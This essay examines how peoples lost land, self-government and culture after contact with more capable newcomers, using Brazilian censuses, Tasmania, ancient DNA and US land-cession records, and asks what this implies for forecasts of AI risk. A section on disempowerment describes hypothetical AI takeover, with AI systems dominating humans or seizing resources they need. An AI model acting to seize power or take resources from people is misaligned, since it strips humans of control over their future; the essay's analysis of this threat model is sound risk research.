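# Dispossession and loss of self-government after contact with more capable newcomers, and what they imply for AI risk

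## What was lost at contact, and why it matters for forecasts about AI

Between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, peoples across the Americas, Australia, the Pacific, Africa and Asia met newcomers, most of them European, who had better weapons, stronger organisation, more wealth or greater numbers. Some of these peoples died out. Others survived but lost their land, their governments and much of their culture. Contact here means the start of sustained dealings between a people and newcomers from outside its region. "More capable" refers to the newcomers' advantages in these encounters, not to anyone's worth or intelligence.

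People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have turned to this history because AI systems may come to surpass humans in most of the abilities that matter for holding power. All of humanity would then be in roughly the position of the earlier inhabitants. Forecasts based on this comparison depend a good deal on which part of the history one looks at.

### Three readings of the same history

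Forecasters who doubt that AI will kill everyone often start from the record of mass death. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in under ten years. The two deadliest were the Black Death, which killed about 27%, and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, which killed about 15%. The Second World War killed about 3%. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, fitted statistical curves to the share of humanity that conflicts kill each year and got an astronomically low yearly chance of a conflict ending the species. But Steinhardt points out that AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and coordinate, which makes them resemble the epidemics and armies that did much of the killing. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that extinction would take something either historically very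 improbable or wholly unprecedented, so any estimate is deeply uncertain.

One reply is that the world's population is the wrong one to use when calculating a death fraction, the share of a stated population that an event kills within a stated period. Steinhardt's list puts two epidemics in Mexico, in 1520 and 1545–1548, at 1.3% and 1.7% of humanity. They killed some 6 million and 9 million people in Mexico within thirty years, and some smaller regions lost nearly everyone after contact. So a death fraction can be tiny for the world and close to total for one region, and AI would not arrive in only one region.

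Some people go further and compare species instead of peoples. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts argue about AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the worried group started from the arrival of humans among large mammals, many of which then went extinct. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

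So far the argument is about who dies. On a third reading, most peoples who met more capable newcomers survived, and what they lost was control. Someone who holds this view can accept the sceptics' case against extinction and still expect humans to end up badly off. The forecasts themselves leave room for it. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, which is late but a long way from never. (Not every participant need have thought this a bad outcome.)

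Freitas-Groff (2023) found a similar gap in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* using a different method. The paper uses reference classes, which are sets of past cases that supply a base rate for a new one. These include species that met a more intelligent species, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and product recalls. Depending on the class and how the classes were combined, the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 came out between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. For AI control over the resources humans now hold, the range was 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and the second range mixes shares of resources with chances of social transformation, so the gap between the two ranges is more informative than either range alone.

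Those classes do not include conquered peoples, who look like an obvious addition because they were humans, with human institutions, facing an organised rival. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that existential risk from AI has no reference class, because nothing like it has happened, and that picking one is a matter of judgement. That objection applies to conquered peoples as much as to mammals, so using them as a reference class requires a separate argument that the cases are alike.

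### What a people can lose, and how a people can end

Dispossession is the loss of control over land and its resources by force, by law, through debt or by sale under pressure. Self-government is a people's power to make and enforce its own decisions, which it can lose wholly or in part. Cultural continuity is the passing of language, institutions and ways of life from one generation to the next.

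These losses often came together, but not always. The United States drove the Cherokee from their lands in the Southeast in the 1830s, but the Cherokee re-established their own government in what is now Oklahoma. Ireland regained a state of its own in 1922, by which time most Irish people no longer spoke Irish. An account that tracks only one kind of loss would misdescribe both cases.

It also matters what ended. A population is biologically extinct when all its members have died and left no living descendants. In August 2022, officials of Brazil's indigenous agency found the body of a man who had lived alone in the forests of Rondônia for about 26 years. He was the last known member of his people, and no outsider ever learned what they called themselves.

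Group extinction is the end of a people as a distinct society, whether or not its members have living descendants. Castile completed its conquest of the Canary Islands in 1496, and over the following generations the Indigenous islanders' language and political order disappeared. Many Canarians today descend from them, so the Indigenous islanders can be called "extinct" only as a society.

State death is the end of a state's independence, whatever happens to the inhabitants. Britain annexed what was left of the Burmese kingdom in 1886 and exiled the king. The Burmese, their language and their monasteries remained, and Burma became independent again in 1948.

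### Typical for whom?

Whether survival with loss of control was the "typical" outcome depends on whether one counts peoples or individuals. In an invented region with ten peoples, nine have 1,000 members each, and all nine die out after contact. The tenth has a million members and a king. Newcomers' diseases kill 300,000 of its members, and the newcomers then depose the king and govern the rest.

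The measured loss depends on whether we count peoples, persons or states, and all three counts are correct. 90% of the peoples died out, while about 31% of the persons died and the typical inhabitant lived on under foreign rule. A register of states would probably list only the kingdom, and so would show a 100% rate of state death and no extinction.

Whether to count peoples or individuals depends on the question we are asking about AI. If we compare humanity as a whole to a single people, the natural unit is the people, and each of the nine small peoples counts as much as the kingdom. If we are asking what will happen to a given person, individual deaths matter more. But a global population of billions, with armies and governments, arguably resembles the kingdom more than a band of a thousand, and if so, giving every people equal weight would exaggerate the danger of extinction. The number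 of peoples is also partly a matter of convention, since a scholar who treats every village cluster as a separate society will find many more disappearances than one who groups them by language.

The losses recorded also depend on how long after contact they are measured. A people may look close to extinction after fifty years and have recovered its numbers after two hundred, without regaining any land.

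### Settler colonies and colonies of rule

Newcomers also differed in what they wanted. In a settler colony they mainly wanted land to live on, so they had little need of the inhabitants. In New South Wales the British government supplied the workers, first convicts and then free migrants. The settlers' sheep needed the grasslands where Aboriginal people lived, so the settlers mostly saw those people as an obstacle.

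In a colony of rule, the newcomers mainly wanted taxes, trade or labour, so they depended on the people already there. From 1830 the Dutch government required villages on Java to grow export crops such as sugar and indigo on part of their land. Javanese farmers did the work, and without them the colony would have been worth little to the Dutch.

Many colonies took both land and labour. White farmers in South Africa took land and then relied on the labour of the people they had taken it from. Wanting labour rather than land also did not ensure that the inhabitants survived. Spanish settlers on Hispaniola wanted the Taíno, the island's inhabitants, to mine gold, but the Taíno population still collapsed within decades from disease, hunger and overwork. Newcomers who depend on people's labour have a motive to keep them alive. That motive gives some protection, but it does not stop epidemics and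 does not always keep mine owners from overworking people.

### Disempowerment and AI takeover

Disempowerment of humanity as a whole means losing the power to command resources and shape the future, with or without mass death. One way this could happen is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against their will. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes takeover from cases in which a group of humans uses AI to rule everyone else, and from cases in which the world grows too complex for humans to steer. Humans might also undergo gradual disempowerment, losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any seizure of control.

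Bales, a philosopher, distinguishes two kinds of power. One has power over someone to the extent that one can get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and the part of it that most concerns Bales is the capacity to build a flourishing life. From this come three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Legitimacy matters because a basketball coach has power over a team that has agreed to be coached, and nobody would say the coach disempowers it.
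- Incapacitation: humans lose the capacity to secure food and shelter, form social ties and lead meaningful lives.
- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Given this distinction, humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. They would if the AI systems gained power by dominating them. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. This is power to do things, and one party can gain it without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves other people more capable too.

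Bales argues that the case for human disempowerment needs a further premise, that AI systems will use their power to control humans or will take resources that humans need. Whether they would do so depends largely on the scope of their goals. A stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might never have enough. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants that AI will be vastly more capable than humans and will pursue goals of the second sort, but that the existing arguments for those premises are speculative.

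Of the three forms, disenfranchisement is closest to the loss of self-government. Bales describes a version that would leave humans quite comfortable, in which they keep most of the Earth and run a flourishing society there while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes of it. The nearest historical parallel is a reservation, though a far more generous one than most. Incapacitation could follow from dispossession, since people who lose their land may be unable to feed themselves. The loss of cultural continuity does not clearly fit any of the three forms. Bales comes closest to it in remarking that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping what humans want and believe.

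The settler colony and the colony of rule also have counterparts in AI scenarios. According to Bales, AI systems would gain from power over humans only while they could use human labour or had reason to fear human resistance. Once neither was true, they might leave people alone, or they might take what people need to live, much as settlers did.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Writers on AI risk have long accepted that people survive in some of the worst outcomes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work made "existential risk" a standard term, applies it both to extinction and to events that, in words Bales quotes, "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable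 collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but locked into a terrible form.

These authors draw the line so widely because of what they think is bad about extinction. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction would cut off everything humanity could have achieved over thousands of generations, and that other outcomes could also erase this potential. If the lost future is most of the loss, then an outcome that destroys that future but leaves the population alive belongs in the same category.

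Disempowerment is not always an existential catastrophe, partly because it can be temporary. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Burma lost its independence for 62 years, and a loss of that kind, however bitter, would not meet either definition if it befell humanity. The choice of definition still matters, because a steep fall in humanity's prospects could count as a catastrophe under the second even if some chance of recovery remained.

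The second concerns who counts as humanity. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord does not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. If AI systems controlled the future and brought about much of value, that might therefore not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even though humans would have lost control.

In practice, people do not always separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. Miotti, of the organisation ControlAI, sorts expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines, and his "extinction doctrine" covers both outcomes. The forecasters in the 2023 project used a narrower definition of catastrophe, extinction or unrecoverable collapse, which would exclude a future in which billions of healthy people lived under AI rule.

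It is so far only a hypothesis that most peoples survived contact but lost control. Was this the typical outcome, and how should we count? Could we detect such a loss from records of deaths, or from forecasts based on them? And if the outcome was typical among human peoples, can we infer anything from their survival about humans who face AI?

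## Population counts: which peoples died out and which survived

The fullest counts come from Brazil. Portuguese colonisation began there in the sixteenth century, but some Amazonian peoples met outsiders only in the twentieth, when officials, missionaries and anthropologists could count them. Brazil is also the hardest case for the hypothesis that most peoples survived contact, because most of the peoples who once lived there probably no longer exist.

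### Crash and recovery in Brazil

Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 surviving peoples in Brazil, using censuses that mostly go back 40 to 50 years. They dated contact from the first sustained peaceful dealings with outsiders, which often came well after violence and disease had reached a people.

Every series of censuses showed signs of a crash in the twentieth century. The 22 peoples with an estimate from before contact (45 years before, on average) had then been 5.5 times as large, on average, as they were at contact. A people that shrinks by that factor loses 82% of its members. On average, the 24 peoples with a census at contact and at least one more in the next 20 years lost a further 43% and reached their lowest count 8.6 years after contact. A people that went through both declines would be left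 with about a tenth of its original population.

Most of the surviving peoples recovered quickly. About 85% of them grew over the period after contact, most by 3–4% a year, among the highest rates on record for any human population. A people growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Some of this growth came from immigration and groups merging. Epidemics also tend to kill the very young and the old, so the survivors were mostly of childbearing age.

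These societies were small, with a median of 245 members at contact. Hamilton and colleagues could find the lowest count at or after contact for 128 peoples. These low points had a median of 108 and ranged from 2 to 3,086. Several peoples were still close to extinction when the paper appeared, including the Akuntsu, with five members, and the Juma, with four.

A simulation estimated the risk of extinction over 100 years for peoples of between 2 and 1,024 members, with 1,000 runs for each set of conditions. Women in the model had 5.8 children on average, a figure taken from 81 small-scale societies, and death rates were higher in the first 20 years to match the crash in the censuses. A people counted as extinct once only one person remained. Peoples that started with two members died out in 98% of runs, and peoples with more than 500 almost never did. Chance decides the outcome in the smallest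 groups, since a few deaths or several boys born in a row can end the group however good the conditions are. Changes in the severity of contact made the most difference to groups of about 15.

### Survivorship bias and the figure of 75%

The sample of 238 peoples includes only those that survived. If ten peoples each fell to 100 members and eight then died out, the censuses would show only the two that recovered. So the median of 108 shows that a people can recover from about a hundred members, but not how often that happens. Hamilton and colleagues treat 108 as a rough minimum viable population, but a sample of survivors doesn't support that conclusion. The simulation has the same weakness because its death rates after contact come from 24 peoples that survived, so it probably understates how likely extinction was.

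They put the missing peoples at about 75% of known societies, but give no calculation or source. The figure refers in one place to Brazil after the colonisation of the sixteenth century and in another to the Brazilian Amazon.

The 76% figure may rest on a round number. According to the *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples*, up to 1,000 distinct tribes may have existed in Brazil before colonisation. If 238 of 1,000 remain, the loss is 76%, though the match could be a coincidence. The Directory's own count of survivors is 197, which would make the loss 80%. Brazil's 2022 census recorded 391 Indigenous ethnic groups, which would make it 61%.

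The starting number is even less certain than the number of survivors. "Up to 1,000" is an upper limit, and a lower starting number would mean a smaller loss. The ethnologist Curt Nimuendajú's 1943 map locates 1,400 living and extinct tribes, according to Berta Ribeiro's *Perspectivas Etnológicas para Arqueólogos (1957-1988)* (1990). But the map also covers neighbouring countries and draws on sources from different centuries, so it is not a count of the peoples alive in Brazil at any one time. Most of Brazil's peoples probably ended as distinct societies, but the precise figure of 75% deserves little weight.

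### How much of the loss was disease

Disease caused many of the deaths. For *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) collected records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Three quarters were outbreaks of measles, influenza or malaria. The median epidemic killed 32 of 180 people, or 18%, within a year. The mean death rate was 25%, and the highest was 97%.

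A single epidemic of average severity, killing 25% of a people, cannot account for the crashes in the Brazilian censuses. It would take six such epidemics, with no births in between, to kill more than 80%. Epidemics did come in series, about seven years apart on average and closer together soon after contact, but violence, hunger and displacement probably account for part of the decline. Some of the worst epidemics may have left nobody to describe them. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) describes an unsettled dispute among scholars over whether the decline across the Americas was due mainly to susceptibility to new diseases or to killing, famine and forced removal.

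Walker and colleagues found that epidemics became less deadly over time, and also the longer a people had been in contact. Their model gives a death rate of 24% a year for a contact in 1963 and 10% for one in 2015. Each trend alone explains only about a fifth of the variation. They cannot say how much of the improvement came from immunity rather than medicine, but some of their cases point to medicine. When a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay came into contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave them antibiotics and food, and only one person died. Among the Yora of Peru, dozens died within a few weeks after missionaries who had cared for them for up to six months went on leave.

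By the late twentieth century, whether people survived first contact depended a good deal on what the newcomers chose to do. The average death rate may be too low, because much of the material comes from a website about the Indigenous societies that exist in Brazil today. Several deadly contacts, such as those with the Zuruahã in 1978 and the Zo'é in 1982, are also missing because good records are lacking.

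### Ribeiro's list of extinct peoples

Measuring how often peoples died out requires a list that includes those that did. Darcy Ribeiro, an anthropologist at Brazil's Indian Protection Service, published one in 1957. According to Berta Ribeiro, he traced 230 peoples that had existed in 1900 and found that 143 still existed. The other 87, or 38%, had disappeared within 57 years.

Ribeiro also sorted the peoples into four categories by their dealings with Brazilian society. *Áreas Culturais Indígenas do Brasil; 1900-1959* (Galvão 1960) used the same categories and defined them. Isolated peoples had only accidental contact with other Brazilians, and peoples in intermittent contact met them occasionally. Peoples in permanent contact dealt with them directly and constantly. Integrated peoples worked for them or produced goods for their markets. Ribeiro's figures were as follows.

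| Category | Peoples in 1900 | Peoples in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 105 | 33 |
| Intermittent contact | 57 | 27 |
| Permanent contact | 39 | 45 |
| Integrated | 29 | 38 |
| Extinct | – | 87 |

In 1900, 30% of the peoples were integrated or in permanent contact. By 1957 this was true of 58% of those that remained. Ribeiro held that none of the peoples, including the integrated ones, had dissolved into the rest of the population. Peoples either disappeared or lost most of their language and customs but still saw themselves as Indigenous. The second outcome is close to what the hypothesis describes.

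*Identidades Indígenas*, a chapter of the textbook *Índios do Brasil*, explains that Ribeiro counted a community as Indigenous if it traced itself to the peoples who lived there before Columbus, saw itself as distinct from the national population, and had neighbours who agreed. A people could therefore become "extinct" in the table without anyone dying, if its members stopped presenting themselves as Indigenous. It could also be listed as extinct because officials had lost track of it.

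*População Indígena* (Melatti 2004) lists Ribeiro's entry for each people beside its population in about 2000. In its tables, 24 of the peoples marked as extinct have living members, 9,410 in all. If all 24 were among the 87 peoples counted as extinct, at most 63 had died out, and the loss falls from 38% to 27%.

Some of the 24 were plain mistakes. Ribeiro knew of two peoples called Canamari and marked as extinct the one that still exists, which had 1,327 members in 2000. Others were nearly gone. In 2000, the Aruá had 6 members and the Karipuna of Rondônia had 20. Hamilton and colleagues also include both as peoples that apparently recovered from single-digit numbers, so the same two peoples have served as examples of both extinction and resilience.

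Elsewhere in Brazil, colonial missions had gathered members of many peoples into villages, where they intermarried and gave up their old identities, often for a new one tied to the village and its land. According to *Identidades Indígenas*, provincial governments misused a land law of 1850 to argue that the villagers were no longer Indigenous, which let the governments treat the land as vacant and sell it. Many villagers then hid or abandoned their Indigenous identity. From about 1970 some communities reclaimed it, partly because they needed land, with support from missionaries and anthropologists.

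Ribeiro's list also has errors in the other direction. He had no data for 33 of the peoples he believed to be alive and put down 500 members for each. One of them, the Agavotucueng, has apparently never been found. Several other names on the list belonged to branches of a single people, the Yanomami. Other peoples stopped existing as separate groups, though their members lived on in another group. The Maco, for instance, seem to have merged into the Yanomami, and when a linguist studied their language in the 1960s, only three middle-aged people still spoke it.

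### Peoples once expected to vanish

*Índios*, a text from Brazil's education ministry, calls Ribeiro's forecast no less frightening than his count. Many readers concluded that Brazil's Indigenous peoples were bound to die out, though Melatti says Ribeiro did not intend that conclusion. Ribeiro estimated their population in 1957 at between 68,100 and 99,700, which was probably too low. By about 2000, the figures Melatti collected totaled 336,919, excluding isolated peoples and most Indigenous people living in cities. The 2022 census counted 1.69 million.

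Births explain part of this rise, but in the Northeast much of the increase came from communities reclaiming their identity. Ribeiro had found at most 9,250 Indigenous people there, while Melatti's tables show 44,749. The 2022 census also asked more people whether they were Indigenous than the previous census had.

Numbers rose similarly elsewhere. The United States census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020, 3.7 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 9.7 million gave it alone or with another. Births alone could explain that increase only if the population had grown by 3.1% a year for 120 years, so many of the 9.7 million must come from mixed families or from families that earlier censuses counted as something else. In Australia, where officials in the early twentieth century widely expected Aboriginal people to die out, the 2021 census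 counted 812,728 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Māori numbers also fell and then recovered.

The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, an Australian island, are the best-known case of a people declared extinct while their descendants were alive. Several thousand probably lived there when British settlers arrived in 1803. War and disease killed most of them within thirty years, and the government removed about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where many more died. In 1847 it moved the remaining 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart. Truganini, a woman from this group, died in 1876, and the colonists took her death to be the end of the Aboriginal Tasmanians.

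Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island to an Aboriginal mother, lived until 1905, raised a large family and recorded songs in her language on wax cylinders. Other families lived on the smaller islands of Bass Strait, descended from Aboriginal women and the seal hunters who had abducted or bartered for them. The authorities knew about these families and later set aside a reserve for them, but classed them as "half-castes". They defined extinction by race, so they did not count a person with a European father as a survivor.

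In 2021 about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though some trace their Indigenous ancestry to the mainland, and Tasmanians disagree about who belongs to the Aboriginal community. Nobody has grown up speaking any of the original languages for over a century, and the community now uses palawa kani, a language reconstructed from word lists and recordings. Aboriginal Tasmanians came close to biological extinction, and today's community descends from a small number of women. Any estimate of the share of the island's people who died would be very high. Tasmania is therefore weak support for the idea that people typically survived and lost only control.

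### Replacement in prehistoric Europe

All of these encounters happened in the last five centuries, and the newcomers kept written records. Geneticists can study much older encounters using ancient DNA. By comparing DNA from the bones of people who lived before and after a migration, they can estimate how much of the later population's ancestry came from the earlier inhabitants.

Olalde and colleagues (2018), in *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe*, analysed genomes from 400 prehistoric Europeans. They found that people associated with Bell Beaker pottery began arriving in Britain around 2450 BC, and that within a few hundred years only about 10% of the ancestry there came from the earlier inhabitants, farmers whose ancestors had built the first stages of Stonehenge.

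*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft et al., 2024) found that farmers quickly replaced Denmark's hunter-gatherers around 5,900 years ago, with little mixing. About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the steppes of eastern Europe replaced the farmers just as quickly.

With Britain and Denmark as the reference class, we would expect the earlier population to leave few descendants and no known language or institutions. That is much worse than the usual result of colonial conquest, at least for large populations.

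But the share of ancestry replaced does not measure the share of people killed. Suppose newcomers make up a tenth of a population, marry only among themselves, and grow 1% a year faster than everyone else. They will be nine tenths of the population after about 440 years, or about 220 years if they grow 2% faster. A small advantage in food or health, sustained for centuries, could therefore produce a replacement on the scale seen in Britain without a massacre. Genomes alone cannot rule out a massacre, or an epidemic that reduced the earlier population before the newcomers came. It is also unclear how far the Beaker newcomers were "more capable" than the farmers they replaced, although they brought metalworking.

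Britain and Denmark are also extreme cases. Olalde and colleagues found that Beaker pottery in Iberia spread with little sign of migration from central Europe. A later study by Olalde and others found that steppe ancestry did reach Iberia and had replaced about 40% of the local ancestry by about 2000 BC. So the choice of region alone can change the answer from nearly complete replacement to a minority contribution.

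### Persons, small societies and large populations

Individuals in the Americas fared very badly, even where their people survived as a group. Collen and colleagues cite estimates that the Indigenous population fell by between 75% and 95%. That decline ran over several generations and includes children who were never born, so it is not quite the chance that any one person was killed. But in the Brazilian population series that show a decline at contact, three in four peoples lost more than 80% of their members, some within a few years. Summarizing this record as one in which most peoples survived would be misleading, even if that were true of Brazil.

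Small societies often died out. By Ribeiro's count, corrected with Melatti's figures, up to 27% of Brazil's indigenous peoples disappeared in 57 years, and losses over the previous four centuries were probably greater. The hypothesis fails for societies of this size, or at best holds for a minority of them.

Large populations were more likely to survive. Melatti reproduces figures from 1994 in which the Indigenous share of the population is about 51% in Bolivia, 48% in Guatemala and 38% in Peru, but 0.16% in Brazil. The shares tend to be highest where the Inca empire and the Maya civilisation were. Differences in how countries define "Indigenous" are too small to explain a gap of that size. However, some large populations were lost early. The societies on the banks of the Amazon and the Brazilian coast, the most densely settled parts of Brazil, were among the first to disappear. Melatti describes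 the Indigenous population of the Caribbean islands as totally extinct by the early seventeenth century, although many people in Puerto Rico and elsewhere have Taíno ancestors.

Size helps a people survive because the same proportional loss leaves more people alive. A people of 200 that loses nine tenths of its members has 20 left, and a bad year can wipe them out. If humanity lost nine tenths of its members, some 800 million people would remain, and the bad luck that ends very small groups would not threaten them.

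That reasoning applies to a temporary shock. In the simulation of Brazilian peoples, the extra deaths stop after 20 years. Hamilton and colleagues expect isolated peoples to recover only if they keep enough protected land to feed themselves and grow in number, which depends largely on the newcomers.

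## Land and treaty records in the United States

The United States has unusually good records of how much land its Indigenous peoples kept, because the government acquired most of the country's territory from Native American tribes through written agreements. In American law, a tribe is a people of any size with its own government. The agreements record which tribe gave up which land, when, and in return for what.

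### How much land the tribes lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, compared the land each tribe once held in the 48 contiguous states with the land it holds now. They drew on treaties from 1722 to 1883, the federal schedule of land cessions from 1784 to 1894, court records of tribes' land claims from 1946 to 1978, and the tribes' own archives. They checked the results against maps collected by Native Land Digital, an Indigenous-led organisation.

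The researchers took each tribe's earliest location in these sources, which was often the land it held before its last forced move in the nineteenth century. They matched this with the tribe's present land case by case, because the same tribe often appears under several names. This produced 616,157 paired records.

They measured the total loss in two ways. The first counts each piece of land once, however many tribes used it. By this measure, tribes once had a documented presence on 7.0 million square kilometres, roughly nine tenths of the contiguous United States, and now have a recognised presence on about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. The second counts each piece of land once for every tribe that used it. By this measure, the historical total was 54.9 million square kilometres, an average of about eight tribes for each piece of land, and it has fallen by 98.9%.

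The second figure is higher because it counts shared land once for each tribe that used it. In a hypothetical county of 1,000 square kilometres, five tribes each used all the land. One now has a reservation of 50 square kilometres, and the other four have none. The area held by any tribe has fallen by 95%, but the tribes' combined holdings have fallen by 99%, from 5,000 square kilometres to 50. The first measure is better for estimating how much of the country changed hands, and the second for estimating the tribes' combined losses.

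Of the tribes in the historical data, 42.1% have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises as theirs. The others all have less land than they once had. They hold on average 2.6% of their historical area, and half of them hold 0.4% or less.

Many tribes also ended up far from home. The average distance between a tribe's historical and present lands is 239 km, with a median of 131 km and a maximum of 2,774 km. The Modoc came from the Klamath Basin, on the border of California and Oregon, and some of their present land is 2,565 km away in Oklahoma. The calculation pairs every place a tribe once held with every place it holds now, so the distances measure how far its land base shifted, not the routes people walked.

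The new land was often worse. It gets about 23% less rain than the old land and has nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C), and it is 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. But it is also lower and less rugged, which may make it easier to farm. Poor land may be one reason for the low incomes and poor health on many reservations.

### How far to trust the figures

Farrell and colleagues measured historical land by county, counting a tribe as present throughout any county where it had territory. They measured present-day land in much smaller census blocks. Counties in the West can be huge, so a people who used a single valley in San Bernardino County, California, would be recorded as present across an area larger than Denmark. Farrell and colleagues used counties because Indigenous boundaries moved and overlapped, and sharp lines would have left land out.

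This method overstates how much land each tribe once held, and therefore how much it lost, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If it doubled every tribe's true area, the average share remaining would be 5.2% instead of 2.6%, and the 98.9% loss would be 97.8%. The 93.9% figure is affected even less, because land that one tribe didn't use usually belonged to another. The historical record also omits some tribes and territories, which makes the losses look smaller.

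The study's figure for present-day tribal land is probably too high, because it includes Oklahoma Tribal Statistical Areas, which the Census Bureau draws around former reservations where tribes now own little of the land. The federal government holds about 56 million acres (227,000 square kilometres) in trust, meaning it has legal title but must manage the land for the benefit of tribes or their members. That is about half of the present-day area in the study. If only trust land is counted, the loss is about 97%.

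The land data also do not distinguish peoples who died out from those who survived without land of their own, so the 42.1% is not a rate of extinction. The Little Shell Chippewa of Montana had members and leaders but no reservation for more than a century before the federal government recognised them in 2019. Other peoples joined a neighbouring tribe and share its land, and a few died out.

### Owning land and governing it

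Owning land is different from governing it. A Norwegian who buys a farm in Minnesota owns the farm, but Minnesota still governs it. If thousands of Norwegians bought farms there and obeyed only Norwegian law, the state would struggle to govern that land, even though each sale was ordinary. Tribes that sold land to individual colonists risked losing the power to govern it in this way.

In 1763 the British Crown barred private purchases of Indigenous land, and in 1790 Congress did the same. From then on a sale required a treaty between governments, and it changed the border between them as well as the ownership of the land. The rule protected tribes from some frauds but left them with only one lawful buyer.

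The Supreme Court confirmed in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) that tribes had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the United States. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades, 2000) argues that this restriction kept prices low because Americans could not bid against each other.

### When taking becomes cheaper than buying

The United States was militarily stronger than any single tribe from early on, but it still paid for land. Kades argues that it did so because wars were ruinous even for the winners. King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, damaged or destroyed over half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than driving the inhabitants off it.

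In "Raid or Trade?" (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney modeled the choice between fighting and negotiating. Each side compares what it expects to gain from fighting, minus its losses in the war, with what it could get from a deal, minus the expense of negotiating. Because war destroys lives and property, there is usually a deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting if they agree about who would probably win.

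Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to the tribe that lives on it. A war would cost the settlers 40 and the tribe 10, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Negotiating would cost the settlers 20, because they would have to find out who holds the land and agree on its boundaries.

If they fight, the settlers can expect half of 100, less 40, which is 10. So they will pay up to 70 for the land, since 100 less 20 less 70 also leaves them with 10. The tribe can expect half of 100, less 10, which is 40, and it will not sell for less. Any price between 40 and 70 is better for both than war.

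An epidemic then kills much of the tribe while more settlers arrive, and the settlers' chance of winning a war rises to 90%. A war would cost the settlers 40, but the government later sends an army, and taxpayers elsewhere cover 35 of that cost.

| | Settlers' chance of winning | War cost the settlers bear | Settlers' expected gain from war | Most they will pay | Least the tribe will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
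| Early contact | 50% | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| After the epidemic | 90% | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| With an army | 90% | 5 | 85 | No price | 0 |

The epidemic alone lowers the price of the land but doesn't cause a war. War comes when someone other than the settlers pays for the fighting. Even if the tribe gave up the land for nothing, the settlers would have only 80 left after the costs of negotiating, while fighting is worth 85 to them. Taking the land is then cheaper for them than buying it, even though the war wastes 50 in total and a negotiation would have cost only 20.

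*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) restates the model in equations and centres it on this shifting of costs. Its example is Acadia, in what is now Atlantic Canada, where French colonists and the Mi'kmaq lived in peace for more than a century. The colonists had almost no state support, so they would have had to pay for any war themselves. The peace ended when British forces deported most of the colonists, starting in 1755.

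### Testing the model against treaties and battles

The timing of treaties and battles in the United States broadly fits the model. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, Anderson and McChesney found that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. They linked the change to the standing army that the government created for the Mexican War in the 1840s. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* reports a second cause from their work, which is that bargaining became harder on the Plains, where peoples followed the bison and their claims to land were less clear to outsiders.

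Newer data make the army a less convincing explanation. *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* covers violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870, and small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts. Killing stopped when state institutions arrived. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that settlers fought mainly because an army would do it for them, although counting deaths is not quite the same as counting battles. Fewer people died where the tribe was well organised and militarily strong, which does fit the model.

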